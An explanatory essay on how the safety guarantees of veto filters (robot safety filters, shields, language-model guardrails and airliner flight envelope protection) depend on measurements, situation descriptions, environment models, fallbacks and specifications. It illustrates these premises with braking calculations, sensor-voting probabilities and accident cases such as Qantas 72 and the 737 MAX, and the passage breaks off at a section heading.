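# How the guarantees of safety filters depend on their environment model and their description of the situation

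## What a veto filter promises, and on what conditions

A veto filter checks each action a system is about to take and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. The filter does not choose the goal. A separate part, the planner, proposes the actions. The planner can be almost anything, such as a hand-written controller, a robot policy learned by trial and error, a language model, or a human pilot. Control engineers usually call veto filters safety filters, and people who work on language models call them guardrails.

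A veto filter is attractive because nobody has to understand the planner. Even though a neural network that drives a car may be far too complicated to prove anything about, the filter between the network and the brakes may be simple enough for a proof. But the proof is about a model of the car and the road, and it applies to a real car on a real road only under certain conditions.

### Monitor, intervention and fallback

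Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, reviewed the filter designs used in robotics and found that they share a three-part structure. The monitor tests the proposed action. The intervention scheme determines what happens if the action fails the test. Some filters switch to a different action, while others adjust the proposed one as little as possible. The fallback is an action or policy that the filter holds in reserve, such as braking to a stop.

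The fallback matters even if the filter never applies it, because the monitor uses it to test each action. An action passes if, after the planner has taken it, the fallback could still keep the system out of harm from then on. Suppose the fallback can do this at the start. Each action that passes ensures that it still can at the next step. When an action fails, the filter applies the fallback instead, which the previous check has already shown will work. By induction, the system remains safe at every step. Hsu and colleagues prove this as a general theorem that holds for every possible planner, including one that tries to crash.

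Many guardrails for language models have only the first of these parts. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, describe such guardrails in terms of the control engineers' scheme and find that they typically detect a dangerous output and then refuse, with no recovery policy. Refusal is then the default fallback, which is harmless enough when the output is a paragraph of text. But if a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, refusing to steer can cause a crash.

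### States that are unsafe before anything has gone wrong

The state of a system consists of facts about it and its surroundings that are enough to predict what happens next. For a car, these include its position and speed, the grip of its tyres and the movements of other traffic. An environment model is the filter's set of assumptions about how the state changes. It is usually written x′ = f(x, u, d), where x is the current state, u the action, x′ the next state and d a disturbance. The disturbance represents whatever the model does not specify, such as a gust of wind, a worn motor or an error in the equations.

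A filter rarely has access to the whole state. Instead it uses a situation description, which may consist of sensor values, symbols, labels, text tokens, or a code learned by a neural network. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a robot with cameras, where the state x produces an observation y, an encoder turns y into a learned code z, and the planner operates on z. Information can be lost between x and y or between y and z.

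The failure set contains the states in which the harm is occurring, such as those in which the car is touching the wall. A state outside this set can still be unsafe because failure may already be unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues make the same point in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before any instrument could detect a fall.

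The safe set is therefore smaller than the set of states without a failure. It contains only non-failure states from which some policy can keep the system in the set forever, whatever disturbances the model allows. A filter has to act at the edge of this set. Engineers can observe a failure directly, but they have to compute the edge from the environment model, so an error in the model moves it.

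It is easy to find a safe set, since a robot that stays parked in a static room will not collide with anything, but it is hard to find a large one. A filter based on the largest possible safe set would interfere only when necessary, but the standard numerical method for computing that set becomes impractical beyond about six continuous variables. Most filters in use therefore rely on smaller sets or approximations.

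### The main kinds of filter

A shield, as Alshiekh and colleagues define it, enforces rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never runs empty". Engineers compute the shield in advance from the rules and a coarse, finite model of the environment. It either gives a learning system a list of permitted actions or corrects the action the system has chosen.

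Barrier-function filters assign each state a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and they change the planner's command just enough to keep that number from falling too fast. Closely related tube-based filters plan a path surrounded by a tube wide enough to contain every deviation that the assumed disturbances could cause, and they require the whole tube to contain no failure states.

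An ethical governor is a proposed component for armed robots that sits between the robot's controller and its weapons. It tests each proposed lethal action against logical rules that encode the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks the action if it breaks a prohibition or if no rule calls for it.

Content classifiers are smaller AI models that guard language models by checking requests and outputs for dangerous material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one that re-routes flagged biology requests to a fallback model, Opus 5, which has less biological capability. Such a classifier's assumptions about what a text could lead to come from the rules and training examples its developers gave it, not from equations of motion.

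In flight envelope protection, the planner is usually a person. An airliner's flight computers limit the speed, pitch, bank, structural load and angle of attack that the pilot's or autopilot's commands can produce. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the wing stalls if it grows too large. According to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023), the company has covered all the critical limits this way on its fly-by-wire airliners since the A320 in 1988.

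### The guarantee and its five premises

Any guarantee for these designs is conditional. If the system starts in the safe set and the following premises hold, no sequence of proposals from the planner will cause the specified harm.

1. The measurements are correct, or wrong by no more than the filter allows for.
2. The situation description separates safe cases from unsafe ones. If an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another, the two states have different descriptions, or else the filter refuses the action in both.
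3. The environment model covers the true behaviour, so that whatever really follows an action is among the outcomes that the model allows.
4. The fallback works. It is available whenever the filter needs it, and its effects are those that the monitor assumed.
5. The specification names the harm.

Even very simple filters need all of these conditions. Hsu and colleagues prove the guarantee for a robot that moves through an unmapped building and refuses any action that would leave it unable to brake to a stop on floor its sensors have already found to be free. The proof assumes that the robot's estimate of its position and speed is perfect, that its sensors never report occupied floor as free, that it moves as its equations predict, and that nothing else in the building moves. The guarantee therefore does not cover a person walking into the corridor.

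*Physical AI*, a survey of robotics (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), points out that the body and its surroundings keep changing while the robot senses and computes, so a target that was right when measured may be wrong by the time the arm moves. A description can also omit something important. The survey's example is a camera image, which can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. Learned descriptions add another difficulty, because training preserves what helps with the task. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in the variable that the choice of a safe action depends on.

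A model that rules nothing out trivially satisfies the premise about the model. Hsu and colleagues mention an extreme model of this kind, in which any state may follow any other. But a filter that used it could never permit any action, because disaster would always be among the possible next states. Useful models have to exclude some outcomes, and each exclusion is a claim about the world that may be false.

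Emergency braking is not always a sufficient fallback. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tested a filter on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one in front. Over 180 episodes, the filter used its fallback in 1,224 steps. In 812 of them, about two thirds, even emergency braking did not meet the filter's safety condition. That condition includes a margin for error, so failing to meet it does not necessarily mean a collision. But the induction described above requires a fallback that meets the condition every time, so the study presents its safety results as observations and claims no guarantee. Software fallbacks can also be unavailable, though with milder effects. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of documentation for developers, a declined request stays declined if the substitute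 model is overloaded.

Mathematics helps least with the last premise. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) observes that most filters assume the relevant hazards are already known. In a kitchen, keeping a person safe may depend on the combination of distance, force, temperature and the object in the robot's hand. A filter that enforces only a minimum distance treats a cup of cold water and a cup of boiling tea alike, so someone can be scalded even though the filter's guarantee holds.

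### A car, a wall and a slippery road

A small calculation shows how a filter can be correct and still fail. A car travels towards a wall at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. Its filter uses the car's speed and distance to the wall, and its environment model contains one assumption about the brakes, that they slow the car at 8 m/s². A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v²/(2a), so the model gives a stopping distance of 400/16 = 25 m. The designers add a safety margin of 5 m. The filter therefore lets the planner drive on until the wall is 30 m away, then applies the brakes.

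If the road is slippery and the tyres can deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop. The filter still brakes 30 m from the wall. After those 30 m, the square of the car's speed is 400 − 2 × 4 × 30 = 160, so it hits the wall at about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h), with 40 percent of its original kinetic energy.

No part of the car malfunctioned. The sensors were accurate, the brakes came on when planned, and the calculation was correct for the model. But on this road, the car had to start braking at least 50 m from the wall to stop in time. For one second, as it travelled from 50 m to 30 m from the wall, it was in states that were in the model's safe set but not in the true one.

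One can blame either of two premises. The first is the model, which did not cover the true braking rate. If it had allowed for rates as low as 4 m/s², the filter would have braked 50 m from the wall, but it would also have done so on dry roads, where half that distance is enough. The second is the description, which lacked detail. "20 m/s, 30 m from the wall" fits both a car on dry asphalt that can still stop and a car on a wet road that cannot, so a filter with only those two numbers has to treat both cars the same. With a reliable measurement of friction, it could distinguish them.

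Measurement errors can also cause a crash. If the road is dry and the brakes are good, but the sensor overstates the distance by 10 m, the car starts to brake 20 m from the wall and hits it at about 8.9 m/s. A delay between measurement and braking also reduces the margin. At 20 m/s, a quarter of a second uses up all five metres.

### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

A safety guarantee can take two forms when the environment cannot be predicted exactly. A worst-case guarantee, which engineers also call robust, rules out failure under any sequence of disturbances within a fixed bound. For the car, this could mean safety on any road where it can brake at 4 m/s² or more. A probabilistic guarantee assumes a distribution of disturbances, such as the frequencies of dry, wet and icy roads, and limits the probability of failure to at most some small number δ.

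A probabilistic guarantee allows failures even when every assumption is true, because δ is greater than zero. Hsu and colleagues consider this tolerable for a robot vacuum cleaner. They are more doubtful about self-driving cars, where the worst events are rare and a statistical assessment easily misses them. The period that δ covers also matters, since some guarantees limit the probability of failure over the whole operation and others limit it separately at each step. Suppose a filter checks ten actions per second and allows a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each. An hour contains 36,000 checks, so the guarantee allows a failure probability of about 3.5 percent per hour if the steps are independent.

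When the probabilities come from data, the guarantee depends on where the data came from. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) constructs filters for robots that move among other agents and describes its guarantees as "distributional rather than worst-case". These guarantees hold only if the cases used for verification and those met in operation come from the same distribution, and if the robot's actions do not change that distribution. If other agents start to behave differently because of the robot, the guarantees may no longer hold.

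Worst-case guarantees are stronger as long as conditions stay within the assumed bound. But someone has to choose that bound, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that real conditions will fall outside it. For example, a guarantee for every road that allows at least 4 m/s² of braking doesn't cover an icy road where the car can't brake that hard.

### The operational design domain

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed it. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include road type, weather and time of day. Hsu and colleagues extend it to safety filters, partly to answer the complaint that safety guarantees are meant to achieve an impossible "absolute safety". In their account, a guarantee specifies the conditions under which a particular system will avoid a particular class of failures. These conditions include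 the bound or distribution that the designers assume for the disturbances.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that manufacturers must describe their system's domain, including its geographic limits, road conditions, weather, lighting and traffic. Someone still has to translate this description into terms a filter can use, for example by establishing the minimum braking deceleration available on the listed roads in rain.

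Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested what happens outside the domain in a simulation that closely resembles the car and the wall. A learned policy drove a race car on three tracks with sharper corners than those it had trained on. The filter's model assumed a friction coefficient of 1.05. At that friction, the policy crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter and, as guaranteed, in none with one. The researchers then lowered the friction to 0.6 without changing the filter's model. Without a filter, the policy crashed in all 60 laps. With a permissive filter setting, which let the clearance to the track's edge shrink by up to 55 percent per step, it crashed in 10 laps and timed out in 2. With a cautious setting, which limited the shrinkage to 8 percent per step, it completed all 60.

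So a filter outside its domain can still prevent most crashes, and a wide margin may prevent all of them in a given test. The cautious setting had no guarantee at the lower friction, but its margin was large enough on those three tracks. It also added about a second per lap on the grippy surface, where both settings were equally safe. Switching to the cautious setting only when the car leaves the domain would avoid the slower laps, but, as Borquez and Fisac note, a deployed system generally cannot tell when its filter's assumptions have stopped holding.

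## Faulty measurements: aircraft flight envelope protection

The first premise of a filter's guarantee is that its measurements are correct. Some of the best evidence of what happens when measurements are wrong comes from airliners, because flight recorders store both sensor values and control movements, and official investigators publish their findings. On an Airbus, the filter is part of the flight control computers, which sit between the pilot's sidestick and the control surfaces on the wings and tail.

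### From the sensor to the elevator

The most important protection in these cases is the one against stalling, which limits the angle of attack. A small vane on the side of the fuselage turns with the airflow and measures this angle. An Airbus A330 has three vanes, each connected to its own air data unit. Each unit also calculates airspeed and altitude from the air pressure at a forward-facing pitot tube and at openings in the fuselage.

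*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on a Qantas A330 accident, describes how the computers turn these values into a command. They first compare the three units and reject any unit that differs too much from the others for too long. Then they combine the values into a single angle of attack and compare it with a threshold. If the angle is too high, they move the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail, to lower the nose, whatever the pilot is doing with the sidestick. An A330 typically cruises at an angle of attack of 2 to 3 degrees.

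Airspeed has its own protection, but it also affects stall protection. A wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so the threshold falls as the Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound) rises.

All the protections are available in normal law, the computers' default mode. After certain faults, the computers switch to alternate law, which lacks full stall protection, and after further faults to direct law, which has no protections. The A330, like most airliners, does not show its pilots the angle of attack, so they cannot easily check the measurement the filter uses.

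### Qantas 72: one faulty unit out of three

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. The vane that measures angle of attack was working, but the unit's processor was probably labelling the values of one quantity as another, and it marked the results as valid. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to the false values by pitching the aircraft down.

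For most quantities, the A330's computers used the median of the values from three units, which a single wrong value cannot shift far. Airbus had a good reason to treat the angle of attack differently. Vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the nose, and vane 1 is alone on the left. When the aircraft slips sideways, both vanes on the right can be wrong together, which can lead the computers to reject the correct value from the left. This happened during a test flight in December 1991, when the two vanes on the right were temporarily wrong.

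Airbus therefore redesigned the calculation. The computers used the average of vanes 1 and 2, one from each side, and kept the third for comparison. If vane 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds instead of the current ones. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight.

The flaw was that when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the next values of vanes 1 and 2 without comparing them with the third or limiting how fast the result could change. A first spike shorter than one second would start the waiting period but end too soon for the computers to reject the unit. If a second spike was present when the waiting period ended, the computers used it in their calculation. On flight 72, the second spike was 50.6 degrees and vane 2 correctly gave 2.3 degrees, so the average was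 about 26 degrees.

At 26 degrees, the stall protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator. A second mechanism, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added another 6. The captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but for almost two seconds this had no effect. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first, and the crew diverted to Learmonth. A larger error would have done less harm, because the computers would have treated a value above 30 degrees as out of range and switched to alternate law, in which the stall protection would not have added its 4 degrees.

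The aircraft's other safeguards against computer faults didn't help much. Each primary flight control computer has two channels that check each other, and separate teams wrote the software for each channel. But both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels contained the same flaw. The channels also received the same spikes, and disagreed only because they sampled the data at slightly different moments. This disagreement made the first computer hand over control of the elevators, but the computer that took over used the same rule and commanded the second pitch-down.

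Airbus's safety assessment had identified one way for false angles to force the nose down. Two units would have to be wrong at the same time, and the assessment put the probability of that below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus engineers also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the design could handle them. The ATSB notes that the accident was the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which was within the certification limit for a fault with "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" effects. So the aircraft met its numerical target even though its logic contained an error that a systematic check of input values would probably have found.

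Airbus first told crews to switch off a unit that behaved this way. It then removed the 1.2-second waiting period and added a check that rejects a unit whose values oscillate.

### Two frozen sensors that agreed

The fault on Qantas 72 affected one unit. On 5 November 2014, two of the three vanes on a Lufthansa A321 froze during the climb from Bilbao, on a flight to Munich with 109 people on board. The recorded values were 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, according to BFU (2015), the interim report of Germany's accident investigators. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, adds that moderate icing was forecast for the climb.

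An angle of about 4.5 degrees was normal when the vanes froze, so the frozen reading had no effect at first. As the aircraft accelerated, the threshold for stall protection fell. By Mach 0.675 it was 4.2 degrees, 0.3 below the value the computers were using. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the stall protection immediately took effect and lowered the nose.

Normally this would correct itself, because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack to the threshold. Here the measured angle could not change, so the nose kept dropping, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three quarters of the way back without stopping the descent. The commander took over after about 45 seconds, pulled the sidestick fully back and levelled off about 4,000 feet lower.

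While the protection is active, the sidestick selects an angle of attack instead of controlling the elevators in the usual way. Releasing the stick selects the threshold, and pulling it fully back selects the maximum. Full back stick worked because the maximum was 5.8 degrees when the protection took effect, above the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees, so the computers could raise the nose. But the maximum falls as the Mach number rises, and Airbus later warned its operators that in such a case even full back stick may not stop the nose from dropping.

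About a minute after the autopilot disengaged, the computers rejected the third unit, the only one with a working vane, because it disagreed with the other two. The crew kept the aircraft level by holding the sidestick more than halfway back. They found no procedure for this in their handbook and exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground, who eventually worked out from the transmitted values that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. Almost an hour after the descent began, the crew switched off the second unit. Because the third had already been rejected, this put the computers into alternate law, which removed the stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally again. It landed with no injuries or damage.

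In December 2014 Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened, and European regulators made the procedure mandatory the next day.

Frozen vanes caused a false alarm on the Lufthansa flight, but they can also keep the protection from acting when it is needed. In November 2008, an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan during a check flight, killing all seven people aboard. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered two of the vanes when the aircraft was rinsed three days earlier, and it froze at altitude, leaving them stuck at an angle normal for cruise. When the crew deliberately slowed down to check the low-speed protections, the two frozen vanes still gave matching readings of a safe angle, so the stall protection did not act.

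### Why voting fails when faults have a common cause

Suppose each of three sensors has a probability p of being wrong during a flight, and that their faults are independent. A majority vote fails only if at least two are wrong, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If p is one in 10,000, this is about 3 in 100 million, which makes three ordinary sensors more than 3,000 times as reliable as one. The actual benefit is greater, because two sensors that fail independently will usually give different wrong values, and the computers can then detect the fault.

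Now suppose that 5 percent of each sensor's faults come from an event that affects all three in the same way, such as ice. The probability of a shared fault is 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or 5 in a million. Independent faults contribute about 2.7 in 100 million, so shared faults account for more than 99 percent of the failures. Adding two more sensors of the same type would nearly eliminate the independent part, but the total failure probability would stay at about 5 in a million.

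Shared faults also tend to produce values that agree. The two Lufthansa vanes froze within about a minute of each other during a steady climb, so they stuck at almost the same angle.

A safety measure can itself be the common cause. Airbus A330s received new cover plates around their vanes to keep ice crystals away from the base. On one A330 with these plates, all the vanes became blocked during a climb, and the stall protection activated as the Mach number increased. EASA (2014), the European aviation regulator, suspected that the plates had contributed and withdrew its proposal to fit them more widely. Airbus had once put the chance of two units on an A330 being wrong together below one in a billion per hour. That estimate came from the failure rates of individual units, which are of little use for estimating the risk from ice.

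Pitot tubes have the same weakness. On a flight at 37,000 feet investigated by Japan's transport safety board (JTSB), icing probably caused both pilots' airspeed indications to fail temporarily. Britain's AAIB (2012) described an A319 in icing conditions whose main airspeed reading fell to 50 or 60 knots while the standby reading fell to zero.

A better defence is to compare the sensors with a measurement that works on a different principle. The angle of attack is roughly the difference between the direction the nose points and the direction the aircraft is moving. When the Lufthansa commander took over, the nose was 3.5 degrees below the horizon. At that speed, a descent of 4,000 feet per minute corresponds to a path about 5.5 degrees below the horizon. The true angle of attack was therefore about 2 degrees, less than half the frozen value. The ATSB lists comparing pitch with angle of attack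 among the measures that could, in hindsight, have prevented the Qantas accident. However, wind and manoeuvres affect this check. It also needs inertial data, which on these aircraft come from the same units as the angle of attack, and on Qantas 72 the faulty unit corrupted both.

Some barrier-function filters in robotics guarantee safety for any measurement error up to a fixed bound. But a bound wide enough to cover a 48-degree spike would leave an airliner with no permitted angle at which to fly.

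### Corrupted data in the computer itself

Measurements can also go wrong outside the sensors. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly lost altitude. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* reports that the autopilot corrected the descent after several seconds. The crew diverted to Tampa, where some passengers went to hospital.

One of the elevator aileron computers was the suspected cause. On the A320 family, these computers control the elevators in ordinary flight, receive the angle-of-attack values and carry out the stall protection. Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft* quotes Airbus as concluding that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". A high-energy particle striking a chip can change a stored bit without damaging anything, so the computer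 may pass every later test.

On 28 November, EASA (2025) issued an emergency directive ordering airlines to replace the affected version of the computer, L104, with L103+. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* reports that more than 6,000 aircraft needed the fix before their next flight. The American regulator, the FAA, also issued an emergency order, which it published in January 2026 as *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

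The cause is still uncertain. A later EASA directive (2026) still calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor", based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. According to the directive, the malfunction could, in the worst case, cause an elevator movement that overstresses the aircraft's structure. It is also unclear whether the protection law commanded the descent or the corrupted data affected ordinary control. The difference matters little for a filter's guarantee, because a proof about the protection law assumes that the computer carries out the law on the data it received.

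In 2011, the ATSB considered whether a particle strike had triggered the Qantas spikes but found too little evidence to decide. It warned that such strikes were a continuing risk to aircraft electronics and that certification rules contained no specific requirements for them.

### MCAS, which had one sensor and was not a filter

People often mention the Boeing 737 MAX alongside these cases. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also pushed the nose down in response to a false angle-of-attack reading. This caused the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

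Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, and certification rules require the control column to get steadily heavier as a pilot pulls towards a stall. MCAS produced this effect by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, while the pilot was flying manually with the flaps up. It was not envelope protection in the Airbus sense, because it did not check the pilot's commands against a set of safe states or set a limit that the pilot could not exceed.

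The original MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two vanes at a time. On the Lion Air flight, that vane read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS did not compare the two readings, so one faulty vane was enough to activate it wrongly. In the calculation above, the probability of this is 1 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 100 million. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had countered it, so a constant error led to repeated nose-down movements.

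Boeing's revised MCAS compares the two angle-of-attack vanes and stays off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also activates only once per high-angle event. With two sensors, the system can detect that one is wrong but not which one. This is enough for MCAS because the aircraft can fly without it. Airbus needs a third sensor because its protection is supposed to keep working after the first fault.

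### What the protection prevents, and how pilots turn it off

Accident reports underrepresent a filter's successes, since flights on which it works rarely lead to an investigation. One exception was an Air France A321 flight approaching Paris in July 2012. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes how the crew did not notice the aircraft slowing down until the protection activated. Nobody was hurt, and the aircraft was not damaged.

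In January 2009, an A320 lost both engines over New York and landed on the Hudson River. Its captain started the auxiliary power unit early, which kept the computers in normal law. American investigators credited this with improving the outcome, because stall protection remained available while the captain held the nose up at low speed.

The total number of accidents that envelope protection has prevented is harder to estimate. The ATSB reports Airbus' observation that modern airliners with complex flight controls have a lower accident rate than earlier generations. But these aircraft also have better engines, navigation and warning systems, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the protections. The protections also do not cover every danger. For instance, automatic ground-collision avoidance is a separate kind of filter.

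An Airbus has no single button for turning the protections off, but pilots can do it by switching off two of the three air data units. As the Lufthansa crew discovered, this puts the computers into alternate law. Recognising that the protection is at fault is harder. On Qantas 72, the first pitch-down was over in seconds, too quickly for any pilot to diagnose the fault.

Turning the filter off has its own risks. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes of Air France flight 447, an A330 flying over the Atlantic, and its airspeed readings disagreed. The computers correctly treated the data as unreliable. As designed, they disconnected the autopilot and switched to alternate law, a control mode without stall protection. The crew therefore lost that protection just when they had no reliable airspeed reading. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

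### When the planner and the filter use the same input

In most of these cases the filter was wrong and the planner was right. The Qantas captain saw the airspeed and altitude on one display fluctuating, compared them with the first officer's display and the standby instruments, and flew by those for the rest of the flight. Because the standby instruments have their own pressure sensors and inertial module, the captain could recognise the bad data, even though he could not stop the filter from acting on them.

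A robot often has no such second source. Its planner and its filter may both use the same camera, or the same encoding that a neural network has computed from the image. In the earlier example, a car's sensor overstates the distance to a wall by 10 metres. If the planner and the filter both use that sensor, the planner proposes to brake too late and the filter lets it. If the sensor makes this error on one trip in 10,000, both are wrong on all of those trips, and the filter does nothing to reduce the risk from this fault. With two sensors that each make the error at that rate, independently of each other, both are wrong on one trip in 100 million.

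Wang and colleagues identify this problem in robots that use one learned model to both propose and score actions, where shared representations and data can make both parts fail together. In their example, a robot approaches an obstacle that is hidden from view. If the obstacle drops out of the robot's internal state, the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. A filter that uses the same internal state would also find the path clear.

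A filter that shares a sensor with the planner can still catch the planner's other mistakes, such as having learned to drive too fast, if the measurements are right. To guard against measurement errors, the filter needs a source that does not fail under the same conditions, so a second camera behind the same fogged windscreen would not be enough.

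## States that the filter cannot tell apart

A filter can fail even if all its measurements are correct. The second premise of its guarantee is that the situation description separates safe cases from unsafe ones. For example, an accurate camera image of an opaque bottle is the same whether the bottle is full or empty, but a robot can tip the bottle without spilling only if it is empty.

### One description, one decision

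A filter's decision depends on the description z and the proposed action u. Suppose states A and B have the same description, but u is safe in A and unsafe in B. The filter receives the same z and u in both cases, so it makes the same decision. It misses the hazard in B if it accepts u, and raises a false alarm in A if it refuses. This is true of every filter that works from z, no matter how much data or computing power went into building it.

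Making the decision random does not help. If the filter accepts u with probability p whenever it receives z, it has a miss in B with probability p and a false alarm in A with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities always add up to 1.

Two states often produce descriptions that are similar rather than identical, and sensor noise adds some randomness. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, extend the argument to this case. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to any set of descriptions. The filter's probability of accepting u can then differ by at most ε between the two states, so

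P(miss in B) + P(false alarm in A) ≥ 1 − ε.

If ε is 0.1, a filter that misses the hazard in B only 1 percent of the time must refuse the safe action in A at least 89 percent of the time. Wan and colleagues credit the result for ε = 0 to earlier work in supervisory control theory, which established that a controller cannot meet a specification that requires conflicting decisions after event sequences it cannot tell apart.

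Remembering earlier observations can help a filter tell states apart, just as two successive photographs of a rolling ball reveal its speed when one would not. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, built a shield for systems whose perception sometimes misclassifies the state. The shield uses the history of actions and observations to estimate how likely each state is, allowing for uncertainty about the perception error rates. It permits an action only if the action is probably safe under every estimate that fits the history. An earlier shield tracked only which states were possible. That design is sound, but Scarbro and Mangal found that it can be too cautious to be usable. The version of their own shield that has a guarantee was too slow for their largest models.

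The original argument still applies to a filter with memory if we replace single descriptions with histories. For example, an opaque bottle looks the same in every frame until something comes out of it, so remembering earlier frames doesn't help the filter tell what is inside.

### What the sensor omits and what the encoder discards

A robot that works from a learned code can lose information in its sensors or in the encoder that turns observations into the code z. If two states produce the same observation, every encoder gives them the same code, and only another sensor or a useful history can separate them. If the observations differ but the codes are the same, the encoder has discarded the difference, and a better encoder can keep it.

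For the car on the slippery road, a speedometer and a distance sensor record nothing about friction, so no encoder could recover it from them. A camera might show that the road is wet, but the encoder could still discard that information.

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) measures how much task-relevant information a sensor provides. It uses this measure to derive an upper limit on the average reward that any policy could achieve with that sensor.

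Encoders discard useful information because their training often does not require them to keep it. In many world models, which are learned models of how a robot's surroundings respond to its actions, the encoder is trained to produce codes from which the next code is easy to predict. A second term in the training objective prevents it from making prediction trivial by giving every image the same code. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that an encoder can satisfy both requirements perfectly while discarding every unstable mode of the system. An unstable mode is a direction in which a small deviation grows unless the controller corrects it, such as the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart.

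The proof constructs a linear system in which the stable part of the state evolves independently of the unstable part. An encoder that keeps only the stable part can predict its next code without error. Its codes also vary enough to satisfy the second term, so the training objective does not penalise the encoder for discarding the unstable part. But no controller that uses only these codes can stabilise the system.

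Toso and colleagues add a third term, which requires the model to reconstruct the actions from the codes before and after them. For linear systems, they prove that if the actions vary enough and the model reconstructs them exactly, the encoder must keep every direction in which the actions can move the state. This guarantee covers a tilting pole, but not necessarily an obstacle that the robot cannot move.

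### Counting the false alarms that a code forces

Indistinguishable states are hard to find directly in a robot's logs, because a learned code is a list of continuous numbers and two logged situations almost never have identical codes. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* therefore takes logged transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken in it and the outcome, and groups those with similar codes and similar actions into cells. It defines the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

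Suppose a log contains 100 safe and 20 unsafe transitions in four cells.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 |

Cells 2, 3 and 4 contain 60 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 60 percent. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all three cells to avoid accepting an unsafe transition, so it refuses at least 60 percent of the safe transitions. The overlap is therefore a lower bound on the false alarm rate of such a filter, and a filter that refuses only these three cells reaches it.

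Half of the overlap in this example comes from cell 2, which contains only one unsafe transition. If the designers tolerate missing that transition, which is 5 percent of the unsafe transitions, the false alarms fall to 30 percent. A better encoder could avoid the miss and still reduce the overlap to 32 percent by moving the unsafe transition into a new cell with only two of cell 2's safe transitions.

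The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. If every cell held a single transition, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so the measure is most useful for comparing encoders with the same number of cells. The bound does not apply to a trained classifier, because a trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell.

### A block in a maze

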